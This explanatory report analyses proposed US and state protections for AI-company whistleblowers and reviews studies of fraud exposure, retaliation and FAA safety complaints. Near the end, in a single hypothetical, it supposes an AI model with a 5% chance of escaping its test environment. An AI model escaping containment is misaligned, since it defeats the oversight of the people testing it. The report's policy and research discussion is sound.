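Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Charles Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, such as those William Saunders described to the Senate.

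The engineer could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. If the company fired her and she won her case, she would get her job back with double back pay, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The phrase still excludes many warnings. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030 describes a substantial danger but hardly a specific one. An email saying that nobody is properly monitoring a particular set of tests is much more specific, and the engineer's report about one model and its test results would probably qualify.

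The words about an appropriate response are more troublesome. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. In the example, the managers would say that they had reviewed the results and found them acceptable. The problem is a little smaller than the critics suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. Removing the words would still be simpler.

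Gitau and colleagues support the bill and list other gaps:

- An evaluator at an outside organisation such as METR is neither the AI company's employee nor its contractor, so the company could punish them freely.
- The bill doesn't mention equity, although OpenAI used the threat of losing it to keep people quiet.
- It doesn't stop an employer from using an employee's visa status against her.
- It covers breaches of federal law but not of state laws such as SB 53.
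- It doesn't protect someone who goes public after every other channel has failed.

The bill would give an employee up to six years to sue in federal court, but only after filing a complaint with the Department of Labor and waiting 180 days for a decision. Those complaints would follow the rules of the aviation law AIR21, which require filing within 90 days. An employee who had read about the six years might easily miss the shorter deadline.

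### The case against wider protection

One reasonable objection employers have to a law like S. 1792 is its breadth. The bill isn't limited to frontier AI companies, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes any set of machine-learning techniques used to approximate a cognitive task. A nurse who thought her hospital's diagnostic software was dangerous could rely on it. Many people would welcome that, but the bill would affect far more employers than the debate about OpenAI suggests. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering only developers of the largest models. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but they opposed the whole bill, not just its whistleblower terms.

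Confidentiality is a harder problem, since the engineer's evidence could help rivals and criminals. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. S. 1792 has no such rule, and would protect her for telling any of the 535 voting members of Congress. But it protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who stole files to prove her point could lose its protection.

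Some managers would also worry that an employee about to lose her job for poor work could protect herself by reporting a danger. But she would need to reasonably believe that the danger was real, and the company could still fire her if it could prove that it would have done so anyway. Having to prove this would make dismissals slower and more expensive, but that is a modest burden for companies that say their own models could cause a catastrophe.

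### Three other proposals in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's labour committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Congress can drop amendments at several points before it passes the final version, usually in December.

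Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had sponsored the House version of S. 1792, but the new draft left out that bill's most important part. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would protect only employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or regulations. It would not protect the engineer, because she has no breach to report.

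The draft might even leave her worse off, because it would override state laws about the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office listed California's frontier safety law, SB 53, among those the draft would "federalize", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that included SB 53's employee protections, California would lose its protection for reports of danger. New York's section 740 would probably survive because it applies to every industry. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would raise leading state protections to a national standard, which is hard to reconcile with a definition narrower than California's.

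ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the draft to fail. On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced a shorter bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the new bill lists no whistleblower protection. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

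### What the recipient could do about the model

Even if the engineer can report safely, somebody has to be able to act on what she says. The table shows what the main recipients could do.

| Recipient | Inspect | Order a halt | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | SB 53 gives no power to inspect | SB 53 gives no power to halt a model | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
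| New York's new AI office, from January 2027 | Receives companies' reports and can require more | No ban on releasing dangerous models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Licensed outside organisations would have access to the largest developers' records | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent | Up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order |

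In California, the engineer could have full legal protection and still achieve very little. The attorney general can seek a penalty only if the company has broken the law, and in her case it hasn't. The attorney general's office could pass her report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but none of them clearly has the power to stop the model either. No American agency has the power over an AI company that CMS had over Theranos.

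New York came closer to giving a regulator a rule to enforce. The original RAISE Act would have banned companies from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Releasing the engineer's model could have been illegal under that ban, so officials would have had grounds to act on her warning. Lawmakers removed the ban in the same amendments that dropped the requirement for independent audits. For someone in her position, losing the ban probably matters more than losing the whistleblower section, because section 740 still protects her report.

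The FRONTIER Act would go further, since it covers models that a company is still developing or using only internally. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The secretary would often need an insider to reveal the danger in time, but the summary includes no protection for insiders. S. 1792 would protect them, but it gives no agency the power to suspend work on a model.

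## What studies of many cases show about warnings and retaliation

Laws such as SB 53 forbid employers to punish employees for certain warnings. Estimating how often employers do so anyway, and how often warnings prove right, requires more cases than a few famous failures. Researchers and government agencies have tallied much larger sets, mostly of corporate fraud cases and aviation complaints.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

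In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first brought large frauds to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with a few special types. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom.

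Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles for each case to find who set off the events that exposed the fraud. Their findings sometimes differed from press accounts. Reporters called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came next with 22, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed ten. Journalists exposed 13% of the 152, but their share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

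The share of frauds credited to employees may be too low, since a worker could have secretly tipped off a reporter. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed and complaints that managers dealt with quietly, so it shows who exposed large frauds but not how likely an employee's warning is to succeed.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the False Claims Act, which lets someone who reveals a fraud against the government collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. This reward is available more often in healthcare because the government pays for much of it. Three settled cases in the sample led to rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

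The researchers checked whether the gap arose because healthcare is heavily regulated or because its companies have fewer layers of management, but the gap remained. Rewards also did not seem to bring many more weak lawsuits, since the screening removed a smaller share of healthcare suits (13 of 30, or 43%) than of other suits (272 of 471, or 58%). But the finding about rewards rests on seven healthcare cases, so it would be much weaker if the researchers had misjudged two or three of them.

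There is less evidence that legal protection brought employees forward. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened their protection, and 5 of the 38 that ended after it. At the earlier rate, they would have exposed seven of the later group, two more than they did. That difference is too small to show that the protection failed, but the figures don't support the view that a ban on retaliation is enough.

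### How often people suffer for speaking out

Dyck and colleagues also found that in 14 of the 17 cases where the employee whistleblower's name was public (82%), the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

The figure shows that people who expose a large fraud under their own names seldom carry on as before, but it is not quite a retaliation rate. One of the 14 was Weston Smith, a vice-president of HealthSouth, who received a 27-month sentence and would almost certainly have lost his job anyway. Another was Carl Vogel, the chief executive of ICG, who resigned within a month of forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. One executive, Donald McLendon, appears in more than one case. The figure also leaves out ten cases in which the whistleblower stayed anonymous and may have avoided retaliation.

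Surveys of ordinary workers find a much lower rate of retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarised, 45% of US workers said they had observed wrongdoing. Of those, 65% had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Among those who did not report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

These percentages mean that about 29 of every 100 workers reported something, and six of those 29 said they suffered retaliation for it. Another 16 saw something and kept quiet. Seven of those 16 did so at least partly from fear, about as many as said they suffered retaliation.

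The survey relies on workers' own accounts and covers every kind of misconduct, much of it presumably minor. The fraud study covers scandals big enough to bring down executives. Neither figure measures the risk of retaliation for someone like Stuart Sneed, who stopped a job over a cracked pipe in Alaska, but that risk is probably well above 22%.

### Companies whose hotlines are busy

Most reports never leave the company. The largest study of these internal reports is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained nearly two million reports from a hotline provider for more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Subjects included harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety.

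Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports tended to do better, although a board might take a rise in reports as a sign that the company is getting worse. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, their 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier draft. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

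| Period | Pending lawsuits at the busier company | Total legal settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

If the average company paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a company with a busier hotline would typically have paid about $8 million. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch also said that companies with healthy reporting systems face fewer and smaller fines. Constantine Cannon is a law firm that seeks whistleblowers as clients. The researchers found no evidence that busy hotlines led to more complaints to regulators.

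Their explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. That is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage staff to use the hotline and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as honest accounts and competent supervisors. The data fit this explanation too, since companies that used their hotlines heavily were older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used theirs less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how hotlines work at a random selection of companies and compare them with the rest.

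Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a quiet hotline as reassuring. It provides less evidence about whether a busy one prevents accidents, because lawsuits are a poor measure of safety. A factory can go years without being sued over a fault that eventually kills someone. Boeing's workers filed 35 reports about the removal instruction, but they lacked a procedure that anyone could follow.

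### Retaliation claims in aviation and pipelines

OSHA publishes the outcomes of workers' retaliation complaints by statute. Those it decided in the fiscal years 2018 to 2023 add up as follows.

| Outcome | Aviation (AIR21) | Pipelines | All laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 13 (3%) | 4 (10%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 4 (10%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 25 (64%) | 10,808 (57%) |
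| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 5 (13%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Other | 0 | 1 (3%) | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 484 | 39 | 19,003 |

About one in five aviation workers who brought retaliation cases received some remedy, nearly always through a settlement. There were too few pipeline cases to conclude much, and three of the four wins came in a single year.

These odds have changed little since the 2000s. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 21% of the complaints OSHA closed in 2007 ended in the worker's favour, but thought the true share might be nearer 19%. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) covered three other laws that OSHA enforces. Workers settled in 21% of cases, usually for very little, and won outright in 2%.

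Either most claims are weak or OSHA investigates them badly, and there is some evidence for the second. According to Johnson's *‘We haven’t done a good job’*, the inspector general estimated that 80% of the agency's investigations under those three laws in 2009 failed to meet at least one investigative standard. This evidence is old and comes from other industries, so it can't show how many of the 330 aviation dismissals were mistakes.

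These outcomes don't establish whether the original warning was true. A worker can win after giving a warning that was reasonable but mistaken, or lose after giving a true one by missing AIR21's deadline.

### How many safety complaints the FAA upholds

Figures on the warnings themselves are harder to find. The best aviation figures come from the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation, which takes disclosures from FAA employees and from people who work for airlines, repair shops and manufacturers. The table combines the office's annual reports for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office* (2022) and *Annual Report to Congress* (2023).

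| What had happened by the time of the report | Disclosures | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No further investigation (no violation, a duplicate, or already investigated) | 112 | 37 |
| Passed to the FAA's safety hotline | 61 | 20 |
| Investigated, violation found | 27 | 9 |
| Investigated, no violation found | 44 | 15 |
| Dealt with through a voluntary disclosure programme | 3 | 1 |
| Investigation unfinished | 53 | 18 |
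| Total | 300 | 100 |

The FAA had upheld nine of every 100 complaints. It had upheld 27 of the 71 complaints whose investigations had reached a yes-or-no answer, or 38%. If it upheld the same share of those still under investigation, the total would rise to about 16 in 100.

Malone's *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, a *Seattle Times* analysis of four years of these reports, counted 728 complaints and found that 8.5% led to a violation. That is close to the 9% above and probably has the same flaw, since complaints still open when the FAA reported would count as failures. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA disputed parts of the article and said it investigated more complaints than the newspaper claimed. AVweb also wrongly described the complaints as being about Boeing. Only 18 of the 127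 that the FAA investigated in 2021 and 2022 came from people at manufacturers of any kind.

The share of complaints that are substantiated depends heavily on whether the count starts before or after they are screened. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which takes disclosures from federal employees, received 178 from FAA staff between 2007 and 2012. It referred 44 to the Transportation Department, which substantiated 39, according to Insurance Journal (2012). That is 89% of the complaints referred, but only 22% of those received.

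### What one more complaint is worth to a regulator

Suppose a regulator has 100 complaints like these and inspectors for only ten. If it picks ten at random, it can expect to find one or two violations. If it first discards duplicates and complaints that describe nothing illegal, about 63 are left, and ten of those should yield two or three. If it also sends 20 to a general hotline, as the FAA did, and picks from the remaining 43, it can expect about four. A regulator that gets thousands of tips has to do this kind of sorting. The FAA's general hotline passed on more than 5,500 matters in fiscal 2022.

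Before anyone reads it, a new complaint therefore has between a one in eleven and a one in six chance of leading to a finding of a violation. That may still justify an inspection, because the seriousness of the alleged problem matters as well as the chance that the complaint is right. A 10% chance that wires are chafing in planes already in service warrants an inspection sooner than a 90% chance that someone filed a training form late.

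A second complaint can make the first much more likely to be upheld if it comes from someone who hasn't talked to the first person. Suppose, as an invented example, that a real fault is five times as likely as an imaginary one to produce a second report. The second report would then raise a complaint's chance of being upheld from 16% to about 49%. But if both workers heard the same rumour, the second report adds almost no evidence.

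Something like this happened in 2022, when four FAA employees made almost identically worded allegations that agency officials had overlooked serious safety problems at a passenger airline. The FAA upheld all four allegations, which account for four of that year's 15 violations. If they concerned the same airline, as seems likely, the office had found 12 separate problems rather than 15.

### Why "not substantiated" doesn't mean false

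FAA investigators check whether anyone broke a regulation, order or standard. In 2021 a mechanic at a charter airline reported losing a job for refusing to fly in a plane before anyone had worked out why its engine had flamed out. The FAA found no violation, but the complaint could still be entirely true if no rule covered the situation.

Many complaints also fail before anyone looks at the facts. The FAA's spokesman told Malone that the agency discards complaints if they contain too little information or if it sees no threat to the whistleblower's job. The second reason is unrelated to whether the aircraft is safe. Malone also found that since 2020 the agency had closed investigations into unqualified workers doing safety-critical jobs and into missing documentation, two of the problems behind the door-plug accident. Those complaints may have concerned other factories, so the FAA did not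 necessarily miss a chance to prevent the accident.

Two agencies sometimes disagree about the same evidence. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (May 2026) described long delays in the FAA's medical reviews, which had affected hundreds of certificate holders. According to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*, the FAA had concluded that the alleged safety risk was unsubstantiated, and the Special Counsel disagreed. The FAA still raised its number of medical officers from 52 to 78 because of the complaint. A tally of outcomes would list the safety allegation as a failure and miss this increase.

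The error can run the other way too. The FAA's reports don't grade violations by seriousness, so an upheld complaint may concern something trivial.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) gives the detail that these tallies lack. According to The Hill's *Senate whistleblower report alleges oversight problems with aerospace industry safety*, the committee's Democratic staff talked repeatedly to seven whistleblowers, all engineers or managers who had worked at Boeing, the FAA or GE Aviation. Shepardson's *US Senate panel faults FAA oversight of Boeing* (2021) reports that the staff concluded the FAA's oversight of certification "has eroded". The accounts of seven people who agreed to talk to a committee investigating the 737 MAX can explain how oversight failed, but they can't show how common such failures are or how often aviation whistleblowers are right.

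### From fraud to safety

Much of the best research concerns fraud, and only some of it is likely to apply to safety. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees expose fraud because they learn about it in their ordinary work, while outsiders would have to look for it. The same should be true of corroded pipes and badly monitored AI tests.

The finding about rewards probably applies less well to safety warnings. A court can recover money from a fraud and share it with the person who revealed it. Tyler Shultz could at least apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission for an award, because Theranos had misled investors. A worker who persuades managers to repair a pipe before it leaks saves a great deal of money, but there is none for a court to recover and share.

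Fraud is also easier to judge afterwards than a safety warning. Investigators can compare the accounts with the bank statements, and the people responsible usually knew what they were doing. Safety warnings are often about probabilities, and honest engineers disagree about what those probabilities are. If an employee says a model has a 5% chance of escaping its test environment and it doesn't escape, that one result can't show whether the estimate was too high.
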